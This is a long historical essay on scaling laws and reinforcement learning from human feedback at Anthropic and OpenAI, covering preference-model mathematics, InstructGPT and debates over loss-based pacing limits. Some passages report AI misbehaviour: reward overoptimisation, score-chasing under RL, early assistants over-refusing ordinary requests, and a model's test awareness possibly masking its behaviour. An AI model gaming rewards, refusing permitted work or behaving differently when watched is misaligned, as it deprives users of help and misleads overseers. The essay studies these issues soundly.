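Neither rule now determines the size of commercial models, because both minimise the compute used in training and ignore the compute needed to answer customers afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model takes less compute to run.

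### What had moved

The formula was public, so other companies could use it without hiring the researchers who found it. Jurassic-1, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG all came from other companies and trained on about as much text as GPT-3, or slightly less. Their developers had copied the formula's division of computing power between model size and training text, including its mistake of allotting too little to text. Researchers outside the original group later corrected the mistake and published the correction.

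The researchers who left OpenAI knew how to apply the formula in practice. They knew to train a series of increasingly large small-scale models before any large one, which settings to hold constant, and how to judge when a curve is straight enough to rely on. Much of this knowledge is tacit. The 2020 paper lists its settings, including the learning-rate warm-up, but no one showed how much the warm-up mattered until four years later.

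Still, other labs also used scaling laws to predict performance. DeepMind used them to develop Chinchilla, and OpenAI was able to continue the practice after losing both lead authors. In its technical report on GPT-4 (March 2023), OpenAI described predicting the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

Anthropic mostly gained time from its researchers' earlier experience. By December 2021, less than a year after its founding, it had trained a model with 52 billion parameters. A new laboratory without that experience would probably have taken longer, and might have followed the wrong allocation rule with less understanding of where it might fail.

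### The habit at Anthropic

Danny Hernandez, Kaplan, Tom Henighan and McCandlish did the work for *Scaling Laws for Transfer* at OpenAI and published it in February 2021, when Anthropic was a few weeks old. They compared models trained from scratch on Python code with models first trained on a great deal of English, and calculated how much extra code would have given the same benefit as the English. That amount followed another power law. When code was scarce, making the model ten times larger helped about as much as having a hundred times more code.

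The company then applied the same method to alignment. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues trained models of several sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and ran each training technique on all of them. They wanted to measure how each technique's effect changed with model size, as well as how well it worked. A technique that makes a small model better behaved may stop working on a large one, or reduce its ability by a growing amount, and tests on a single size would not reveal either problem. The company's 2022 papers on human feedback and red-teaming also compared models of different sizes. OpenAI's researchers had already drawn curves of this kind for summarisation, but Anthropic made them the normal way to present a safety result.

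*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Deep Ganguli, Hernandez and others at Anthropic, describes where the forecasts fail. Particular abilities, such as arithmetic, can improve suddenly, and developers cannot list in advance everything a model might do. In one experiment the researchers asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task nobody had built them for. The models could do it to some extent, and their predictions had a racial bias much like that of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use.

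Public statements about how Anthropic plans Claude are less detailed. An Anthropic researcher interviewed in *Turning compute into intelligence*, from the investment firm publication Air Street Press, describes experiments that reduce uncertainty for the people who decide on big training runs. This is the 2020 method in outline. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a similar point. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text.

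Kaplan's post of 4 December also made Anthropic's loss figures public for the first time. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet from mid-2024 to early 2025. In 2026 the loss fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model on sale, and to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. The figures confirm that Anthropic measures loss consistently, but because they are the losses of finished models, outsiders cannot use them to check how well the company predicted each one beforehand.

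### What loss and computation miss in 2026

The amount of computation used to train a model has become a poor guide to its ability. McCandlish, now Anthropic's chief architect, announced that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Better algorithms improved the models more than larger training runs did, and Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in a single run. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called this "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computer clusters.

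This is consistent with the 2020 laws, which describe one training recipe at different sizes. A better recipe has its own curve, which researchers have to fit separately. This is difficult because some improvements barely show in small runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a technique makes training 1.1 times more efficient in a small run and 4 times more efficient in one 100,000 times larger, so a team that judged it by the small run would discard it.

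Pretraining loss does not capture the effect of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks such as coding and mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904 and 0.902. But on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The three Claude Sonnets with identical losses scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the same index.

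Loss can also improve faster than capability. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Growth in the capability index sped up much less. Comparing companies by loss is even harder because each measures it on its own text. OpenAI uses a sample of its own code, so its 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra cannot be compared with Anthropic's 0.237.

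### Whether scaling work is safety work

The obvious objection is that scaling laws help developers build more capable models for less money, which is the subject of the 2020 paper. *Predictability and Surprise*, by Anthropic researchers, acknowledges that the laws make large models a less risky investment. Some early supporters thought Anthropic would avoid pushing the frontier. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a critical post on an AI safety forum, Dario Amodei gave the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post accepts that this was never a firm public promise. But McCandlish's statement about computation covers Claude models that he says "have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and skill at scaling helped produce them.

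The founders reply, as Hernandez did in 2020, that forecasting serves safety. *The Checklist*, an essay by Anthropic safety researcher Sam Bowman, argues more bluntly that safety work depends on access to the most advanced models, and that the company would lose this access if it were to "botch a major pretraining run". That may be true, but by the same reasoning anything that keeps Anthropic competitive, including sales, would count as safety work.

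The forecasting argument is better but incomplete. Scaling laws predict a model's average error on text, but people who worry about dangerous AI want to know when a model will be able to help make a weapon or deceive its testers. *Predictability and Surprise* made this point in 2022, and it still holds. When OpenAI published its loss curve in November 2026, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him but still thinks the curve is useful as evidence that progress is speeding up.

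OpenAI published that curve to propose using it for an actual safety measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls for developers to agree on limits, defined partly by loss, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. The main objections came from Kaplan, who had led the original research on predicting loss. He argues that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He also thinks companies could easily game it, since customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss and a developer could raise that loss with almost no downside.

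His third objection is that companies under a limit would take smaller models and train them more heavily with reinforcement learning, which tends to teach models to chase scores. In support, he published misbehaviour ratings for four recent Claude models that went through the same later training. The ratings, where lower is better, improve steadily with size, from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. The evidence is thin, as Kaplan partly concedes. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the conclusion that large base models are safer.

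Outside the two companies, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) agrees that the measure is easy to game but argues that a limit on loss would be better than none. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, and would also test finished models and give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

Those evaluators would need to be free to report what they find. Anthropic let METR's staff study how much AI was speeding up its research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and then redacted most of the evidence the staff had found most informative. The company said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason, but in giving it Anthropic concedes much of the objection, that data that would help the public anticipate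 more capable AI would also help a competitor build it.

Scaling is best described as a capability method that safety researchers have put to some good uses. The strongest example is the alignment curves of 2021 and 2022, which researchers used to test whether a safety technique would still work on a larger model. But a forecast used to plan the next Claude serves safety only if a worrying result can delay the training run. Anthropic has shown that it will delay a run for some reasons. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its models from theft.

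## Preference modelling and human feedback at Anthropic, 2021 to 2023

Anthropic had far fewer specialists in human feedback than in scaling. It still released Claude, a model trained partly on human preferences, 26 months after its founding. It could take the training method from published papers, but it had to learn for itself how to keep the training stable.

### The method as OpenAI published it

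People can recognise a good backflip without being able to do one, but it is hard to define one by a formula in terms of joints and velocities. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead asked contractors to compare clips of a simulated robot, which took three to five seconds per comparison. One network learned to predict their choices. Another controlled the robot and practised until its movements earned high predicted scores. Because the first network scored most of the robot's activity, people had to judge less than 1 percent of it, and about an hour of human time was enough for the backflip. Collecting new comparisons during training stopped the robot from exploiting the first network's mistakes.

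Two years later, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the same method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The model continued passages from books, and people picked the best of four continuations, judging cheerfulness in one experiment and vivid description in another. About 5,000 choices were enough for each experiment. People preferred the fine-tuned model's text to the original's in 88 percent of comparisons for cheerfulness and 86 percent for description.

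Summarising articles went less well. After 60,000 choices the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. It had learned this from the labellers, who rewarded copying, perhaps because a copied sentence is rarely inaccurate and is quick to check. The researchers had wanted something else. They agreed with one another on about 60 percent of the four-way choices, but with the labellers on only 46 percent for summaries and 38 percent for cheerfulness, where guessing would give 25 percent.

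Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, put most of their effort into the labelling. They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices. Labellers now agreed with researchers on which of two summaries was better 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another. Guessing would give 50 percent. The team used about 65,000 comparisons to train models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those written by Reddit users in 61 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

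The labelling took thousands of hours, and the reinforcement learning for a model with 6.7 billion parameters took about 320 GPU-days. By September 2020, three months before the group left OpenAI, the published method had settled into three steps: collecting comparisons, fitting a preference model to them, and training the language model against it. The papers on language models had added a penalty to the third step for drifting away from the original model.

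### The mathematics of a preference model

Christiano and colleagues took the second step from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method of 1952 that works much like chess ratings. If the preference model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Only the difference between scores from the same preference model is meaningful, because adding ten to every score would leave the differences unchanged.

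For each pair that a person has judged, training tries to make this loss as small as possible:

L = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

- r_good is the score of the answer the person chose.
- r_bad is the score of the answer the person rejected.
- exp(x) is e raised to the power x, and log is the natural logarithm.

If the chosen answer scores 1 point more than the rejected one, r_bad − r_good is −1, and exp(−1) is about 0.37. The predicted probability that the person prefers the chosen answer is then 1/1.37, or about 73 percent. The loss is log(1.37), or about 0.31, which equals minus the logarithm of 0.73. A language model's loss on text is calculated the same way, except that this model predicts a person's choice instead of the next token.

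| r_good − r_bad | Predicted chance of the person's actual choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 |

Widening the gap lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − P, so a pair ranked the wrong way round changes the model far more than a pair it already ranks correctly with 98 percent probability.

The third step uses a reinforcement learning algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much the language model can change in one update. The total reward is

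R = r − λ × KL

- R is the reward that training tries to increase.
- r is the preference model's score for the answer.
- λ (lambda) is a constant that the developers choose, which sets the weight of the penalty. OpenAI's papers write it as β.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as.

For a single answer, the developers estimate the KL term by dividing the probability that the trained model would write that answer by the probability that the original model would, then taking the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over the trained model's own answers. If training has made an answer 100 times more likely, the logarithm is 4.6, and with λ at 0.1 the penalty lowers the answer's score by 0.46.

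The KL penalty is included because the preference model only roughly approximates human judgment and may be badly wrong about answers unlike those it was trained on. In the cheerfulness experiment, people judged only the style, so Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent. The penalty also discourages the language model from giving nearly the same answer every time.

To test the effects of training a model too much against a preference model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of models against the same one, with penalties of different strengths, and had people rate the summaries. A little training improved the summaries, but with more training, people's ratings fell behind the predicted ones. Eventually the preference model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences, though a developer who looked only at the reward would have thought the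 model was still improving.

### Groundwork without reinforcement learning

Anthropic first published work on the method in December 2021. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) set a target and tested simpler techniques for working towards it, without using reinforcement learning.

The target was an assistant that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful assistant does what the person asks, or asks for the details it needs. An honest assistant gives accurate information, fairly indicates how sure it is, and does not misrepresent its own abilities. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts. Askell and colleagues admitted that these words are ambiguous and can conflict. Because an assistant has to deal with whatever someone types, the three criteria were also much broader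 than anything in the OpenAI papers, where people had judged one quality of one kind of text.

The first technique was a prompt, which is text placed before the user's request. Two of the researchers, Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan, wrote 14 imaginary conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, totalling about 4,600 words. A language model tends to continue in the manner of the text before it, so it answered the real request in the same manner. The models often avoided harmful behaviour, even though the assistant never refused anything in the prompt's conversations. The prompt helped larger models more. The researchers tested all seven model sizes on about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt, but the prompt also reduced their toxicity after offensive openings by more than it did for smaller models.

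A prompt of 4,600 words takes up space and computation in every exchange. To avoid this, Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation, which trains a model without the prompt to match the original model's predictions with it, using the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions as the loss. This differs from training on the prompt's 14 conversations. In their example, a model given the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but training on that list would not make a model predict 64 without the preceding numbers, because it teaches the model what kind of text is common. Contractors could barely tell the distilled model from the prompted one, and preferred the prompted one about 53 percent of the time.

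The researchers also looked for an "alignment tax", a loss of ability caused by making a model behave better. With the prompt, small models wrote worse computer code, apparently because it confused them, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code. On another test, predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt.

One result suggested that human feedback would run into problems. In about 6,000 comparisons, contractors' ratings rose steadily as models grew from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, but hardly rose between 13 billion and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues thought the two largest models differed in quality, but that contractors with brief instructions and a reason to finish quickly could not see the difference.

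The main experiments compared preference models with imitation, in which developers collect good answers and train the model to write more like them. On tasks where answers are either right or wrong, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests, preference models did about as well as imitation. On graded tasks, where answers range from poor to excellent, they did much better, and on some of these their advantage grew with model size. Imitation has to discard all but the best examples or learn from mediocre ones too, whereas a preference model can learn from any pair of answers. One of the three graded tasks used summary comparisons publicly released by Stiennon and colleagues, the OpenAI team that had not moved to Anthropic.

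Comparisons by paid workers are expensive, so Askell and colleagues looked for free ones. Votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and on Reddit show which of two answers people preferred, and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia provides a good and a bad version of the same page. They trained preference models on millions of such pairs before training them on comparisons for the final task, and called this first stage preference model pretraining. With only 500 pairs from the final task, the pretraining made models with more than about a billion parameters clearly more accurate but didn't improve smaller ones. It worked even when the final task, such as summarising, had little to do with Stack Exchange.

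The pretraining worked better when the researchers first reduced the rankings to labels of good and bad, which surprised some of them. The gain was about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs. Their explanation is that a model trained on rankings learns a particular order of merit that it must unlearn for the next task, while a model trained on labels learns only which features matter. An experiment with artificial data supported this explanation.

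### The assistant of April 2022

Four months later the company was using the whole method. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) drew its data from open-ended conversations. Workers typed whatever they liked to a model with 52 billion parameters, chose between two replies at each turn and continued from the one they chose. A conversation yielded about four comparisons.

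Workers did one of two jobs. In the first they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the second they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The company collected the comparisons in three rounds:

| Model that wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The prompted model, after context distillation | 44,000 | 42,000 |
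| The same model, showing the best of (usually) 16 attempts as scored by an early preference model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with reinforcement learning, renewed about once a week | 22,000 | none |

Most of the data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where about 20 prolific workers supplied most of the early conversations. Anthropic chose which workers to keep by the quality of their writing and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Its researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent at OpenAI. This was partly deliberate, since Bai and colleagues hoped that a large and varied set of opinions would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one. They therefore did not adopt the close training that OpenAI's team had introduced for its labellers after its summarising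 model ended up copying from the source text.

Workers did not check many facts, and they often chose replies with web links that led nowhere. As a result, the preference model's worst mistakes were about honesty. In one test pair about how American presidential elections work, it strongly favoured a fluent, well-organised answer that gave the wrong number of electors over one that admitted to not knowing.

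For the reinforcement learning, the researchers used about 137,000 requests from these conversations and another 369,000 that a language model generated in the same style. They set λ to 0.001. The KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1, and they thought it might be unnecessary.

#### Weekly retraining

A preference model is least reliable when scoring answers better than any in its training data, which are the answers that successful training of a language model produces. Bai and colleagues measured this problem by splitting their comparisons in half, training a preference model on each half, and using only one of them for reinforcement learning. The language model's scores from both preference models rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, its scores from the preference model used in training kept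 rising, but its scores from the other did not rise to match. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones.

To address this, they trained the best model they could, had the workers talk to it, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new preference model and a new language model on the combined data. They repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks. They gave the workers several versions of the model at the same time to keep the replies varied.

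The new models were clearly more popular, but they had also been trained with more data and better settings. For a fairer test, the researchers trained one model on 44,000 comparisons from the first round and another on the same number drawn equally from all three rounds, with identical settings. Workers preferred the second model. Judging had become harder in the meantime. The preference model picked the reply that workers chose 74 percent of the time in the first round's data, and 67 percent of the time in the weekly data.

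In the formula that Bai and colleagues fitted for helpfulness, doubling the number of comparisons raises the preference model's accuracy about twice as much as doubling the model's size. For summaries, Stiennon and colleagues had found that increasing model size helped more. The tasks differ too much to treat either result as a general rule, but the helpfulness result gave a company with paying customers a good reason to keep buying human judgments.

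#### Helpfulness against harmlessness

A preference model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful reply. The two goals can conflict, since the most helpful reply to a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful, and a model that refuses every request is harmless but unhelpful.

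The first assistants trained on both kinds of data refused too often, and recommended therapy at the least sign that a user was unhappy. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the data. Workers who were trying to provoke the model always chose the worse reply, so the comparisons contained many examples of what not to say and almost none of an excellent response to a harmful request. The model could score highly just by saying "I can't answer that", which is easy to learn. The researchers wanted it to act more like a hostage negotiator, explaining what was wrong with the request and trying to talk the person out of it. They partly corrected the problem by using more helpfulness requests in the reinforcement learning, and planned to ask workers to choose the best reply in future.

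Part of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness therefore came from a design decision that Bai and colleagues could reverse. Some of the conflict is real, though, and they expected caution to keep making models somewhat less helpful. Larger preference models were less affected. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, the smallest preference model lost 7.4 percentage points of accuracy on helpfulness and the largest lost 1.5.

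Bai and colleagues pointed out that anyone who can use this method to train a model to be harmless can also train it to be harmful by reversing the sign of the reward. OpenAI had done this by accident in its GPT-2 experiments, when a coding error flipped the sign and produced a model that wrote fluent but relentlessly negative text.

#### The effect on ability

Bai and colleagues found that the effect of safety training on a model's capabilities depends on its size, although many people had expected the training to make models less capable. On seven standard tests of knowledge, reading and common sense, small models got worse. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when given no examples to follow, and did about as well as before when given some. The one exception was a trivia test. The training also improved large models specialised in Python programming, although the workers'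 conversations contained almost no code.

The gains were modest, and for programming a good prompt did slightly better than the whole training procedure. The comparison may also be unfair to the small models, because nearly all the conversations came from the model with 52 billion parameters and contained answers of a kind that small models could not write. The important result was that training did not make the large models less capable. A company has little reason to sell the raw model if it can sell a safer assistant that is at least as capable. Researchers who had tested only small models would have concluded that the training reduces capability, which is the best argument in either paper for the founders' claim that safety work needs large models.

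The large models still had gender biases very similar to those of the models they started from, and Bai and colleagues worried that their training had aligned them only "on the surface".

#### Reward and distance

The researchers also compared the model's reward with how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. For much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

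"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2022) explains why, for small changes to the model, reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. The divergence is zero when the model has not changed and can never be negative, so it starts at a minimum and grows as ε² for a small change of size ε. The reward does not start at a minimum or a maximum, since nobody has yet trained the model to raise or lower it, so it grows in proportion to ε. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes four times the divergence.

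This is scaling research applied to safety training, and its proposed uses are what one would expect from a group led by Kaplan. The lines for different model sizes were roughly parallel, so a cheap run on a small model might predict the result of an expensive one. A run that departed from its line might be a warning that the model was learning something unexpected. The explanation holds only while the changes are small, which suggests that most of the training strengthened habits the model already had. That fits the founders' recollection that human feedback had to wait for models good enough to have habits worth strengthening. Bai and colleagues presented all of this as conjecture.

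### How much of it came from OpenAI

The core of the method carried over to Anthropic unchanged. Bai and colleagues wrote that they were following the approach of Stiennon and colleagues. They used the preference model's score directly as the reward because earlier work had, though they said there was "no good reason" to do so.

| Part of the method | OpenAI, 2017 to 2020 | Anthropic by April 2022 |
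|---|---|---|
| What people compare | Film clips, continuations, summaries | Replies in conversation on any subject |
| Loss of the preference model | Based on the gap between scores | The same |
| Largest preference model | 13 billion parameters | 52 billion parameters |
| Training before the human comparisons | Imitation of human summaries | Votes and edits from public websites |
| Starting point for reinforcement learning | A model that imitates human summaries | A model with the prompt distilled into it |
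| Reinforcement learning | PPO with a KL penalty | The same, with a very small penalty |
| Fresh comparisons | During training (2017, 2019), then in large batches (2020) | About once a week |
| Harmlessness | Not a separate aim | Its own comparisons, mixed with helpfulness |

Weekly retraining was only partly new, since Christiano and colleagues had already collected comparisons throughout training. Anthropic's new contribution was to do this with a large conversational model and show, using equal amounts of data, that it helped. Collecting separate comparisons for harmlessness was a bigger departure from earlier work, and OpenAI's next step, InstructGPT, did not train for harmlessness.

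The company lacked practice with reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues admitted that they "do not have much experience applying RL techniques to large generative models" and that some of their runs had become unstable. They also acknowledged that experienced people know many important tricks that can be learned only by experiment. OpenAI's human-feedback team had been collecting such tricks since 2019. Its papers describe some of them, though presumably not all. One published trick is to keep the network that estimates future reward separate from the language model, so that early updates do not damage what the model already knows.

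The author lists understate what the founders brought. Twelve of the 31 people credited on the April 2022 paper had left OpenAI in the group move, and some of them did substantial work on it. Dario Amodei led the effort to build and test the reinforcement learning software. Tom Brown led the engineering, including the work on stability. Ben Mann designed the interface for collecting comparisons. He and Brown had trained and evaluated base models for OpenAI's summarising project, and both are named in its acknowledgements. But newcomers did much of the daily work. Yuntao Bai ran most of the experiments, and Andy Jones built the training software with Kamal Ndousse, who had come from OpenAI.

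Researchers who had not moved to Anthropic also helped. Jan Leike and Jeff Wu, who were working on human feedback at OpenAI, commented on drafts of both Anthropic papers. Paul Christiano, by then running his own non-profit, discussed the first with Anthropic's researchers and commented on the second, as did Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. The acknowledgements don't show how much they passed on, but they do show that in 2021 and 2022 the two companies' safety researchers were still reading each other's unpublished work, despite the quarrel between their leaders.

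The public papers and data were probably enough for Anthropic to reproduce the method. The founders' experience saved time mainly on the work that involved scaling: training the 52-billion-parameter model, running it fast enough for conversation, and testing everything at seven model sizes.

### From the founding to Claude

| Date | Step | Months since founding |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | The company opens | 0 |
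| December 2021 | Preference models, prompt and conversation interface, without reinforcement learning | 11 |
| April 2022 | The full method, with weekly retraining | 15 |
| December 2022 | Constitutional AI, the successor method | 23 |
| Some months before March 2023 | Closed trial of Claude with the companies Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo | Under 26 |
| 14 March 2023 | Public release of Claude | 26 |

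Claude's public release came 11 months after the April 2022 paper and two and a half years after OpenAI's summarising paper. Both figures overstate how long it took to transfer the know-how, because Anthropic held Claude back during 2022 for reasons unrelated to whether the method worked. The fifteen months from an empty office to a working assistant are a better measure. The method entered production use with either the trial or the release.

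Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) describes the product as based on the company's research into helpful, honest and harmless systems. This points to the work of 2021 and 2022, but the announcement does not say how the model was trained. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), published three months before the release, the researchers still trained their starting models with RLHF on people's helpfulness comparisons. In 2025 Anthropic named human feedback among the techniques behind Claude 4, together with Constitutional AI and the training of selected character traits. The company therefore very probably used human feedback for the first Claude and the models in between as well.

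Claude's training probably still uses human preference data, though how much is unclear. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from December 2025, lists human annotation among the company's sources of training data. For the current Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic emphasizes training towards the values in Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave, and says the data may include user feedback.

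## The same technique at OpenAI after the departure

After Anthropic's founders left, OpenAI still had the code, GPT-3, its customers and most of the people who had worked on training models with human feedback. Thirteen months later, its standard product was a set of models trained on human judgments, but with a simpler method than RLHF. Counting only RLHF, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic falls from more than a year to about three and a half months.

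### The people who carried on

A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* wondered whether Paul Christiano's team would leave too. The team stayed, but Christiano left at the end of January 2021. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported his return as a board member of OpenAI's foundation.

His replacement, Jan Leike, joined in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind, where he worked on RLHF and on ways for AI systems to help people judge other AI systems, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He already knew the method, so OpenAI never had to rely on the papers alone. Leike ran the work with Ryan Lowe and left for Anthropic in 2024.

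The team, which had seven members at the split, also grew. In August 2022, Jacob Hilton estimated in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that about 30 of the company's researchers worked on alignment, compared with about 100 on making models more capable and 15 on policy. The alignment researchers had used human feedback to train models to summarise whole books and, in a project called WebGPT, to answer questions by searching the web.

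### InstructGPT

The team's main project was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how they made it. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Lowe and Christiano, four of the paper's 20 authors, had worked on summarising. Of the 20, only Amanda Askell had since gone to Anthropic.

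GPT-3 often continued the text of a request instead of carrying it out. Leike's example, in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), was a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might continue with gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the request were one line of a list on a web page. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

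The team needed realistic instructions to train on, but customers seldom sent GPT-3 any, because it didn't follow them well. Labellers wrote the first batch, basing some of it on uses that companies had described when applying for access. OpenAI trained an early model on these instructions and let customers try it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with its models. OpenAI warned customers there that it might train on what they typed, and their requests became the main source of instructions for the later stages.

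About 40 contractors did the labelling. OpenAI hired them through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after testing how well they recognised sensitive text and how often they agreed with its researchers. The training had three stages:

1. **Demonstrations.** Labellers wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 requests, nearly all written by the labellers.
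2. **Comparisons.** Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same request, and the rankings trained a preference model. This stage used about 33,000 requests, four-fifths of them from customers.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model wrote answers to about 31,000 customer requests, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Labellers judged nothing at this stage.

Ranking several answers at once produced far more data for the same amount of reading. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. But each of the nine answers appears in eight pairs, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the preference model was trained on the same answers so often that it began to memorise them. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one request together and averaging their losses. The preference model had six billion parameters, because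 one with 175 billion was sometimes unstable in training. Anthropic's largest preference model, a month later, had 52 billion.

The third stage made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the damage by adding a term to the quantity that training tries to increase:

r − λ × KL + γ × log p

- r − λ × KL is the same reward as at Anthropic, the preference score minus the drift penalty.
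- p is the probability that the model gives to samples of ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data.
- γ (gamma) is a constant that sets how much that ordinary text counts.

The last term rewards the model for staying good at predicting text while it learns to please the labellers. Adding this term left some losses, but it worked better than increasing λ, which lowered the preference scores and never fully restored the test results. Anthropic's large models lost almost nothing on the tests its researchers chose, but the two companies used different tests and models, so their results don't contradict each other.

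#### Results

Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They chose the answers of a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model over GPT-3's in 85 percent of comparisons, and in 71 percent when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples to follow. They also preferred the larger InstructGPT model about 73 percent of the time to a model of the same size that had gone through only the first stage of training, so the later stages improved the answers.

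The comparison with GPT-3 could have been unfair, because the test requests came from customers who were using an earlier version of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues got nearly the same results when they repeated the comparison with requests that customers had written for GPT-3, and then with labellers who had produced none of the training data.

InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3. When a task required it to use only the information supplied, as in summarising a document, it made something up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It was no less biased, but it wrote about 25 percent less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. It wrote about the same amount when given no such instruction, and much more when told to be toxic.

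A model that has learned to follow instructions would behave this way, and OpenAI's researchers called its tendency to follow harmful ones perhaps its greatest limitation. They had asked labellers to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They postponed the choices involved in teaching the model when to refuse. Anthropic worked on that problem the same spring, and its assistant at first refused too much.

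InstructGPT also made simple mistakes. It accepted the premise when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and offered several theories. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were too many factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspected they had caused the second mistake by telling labellers to reward humility.

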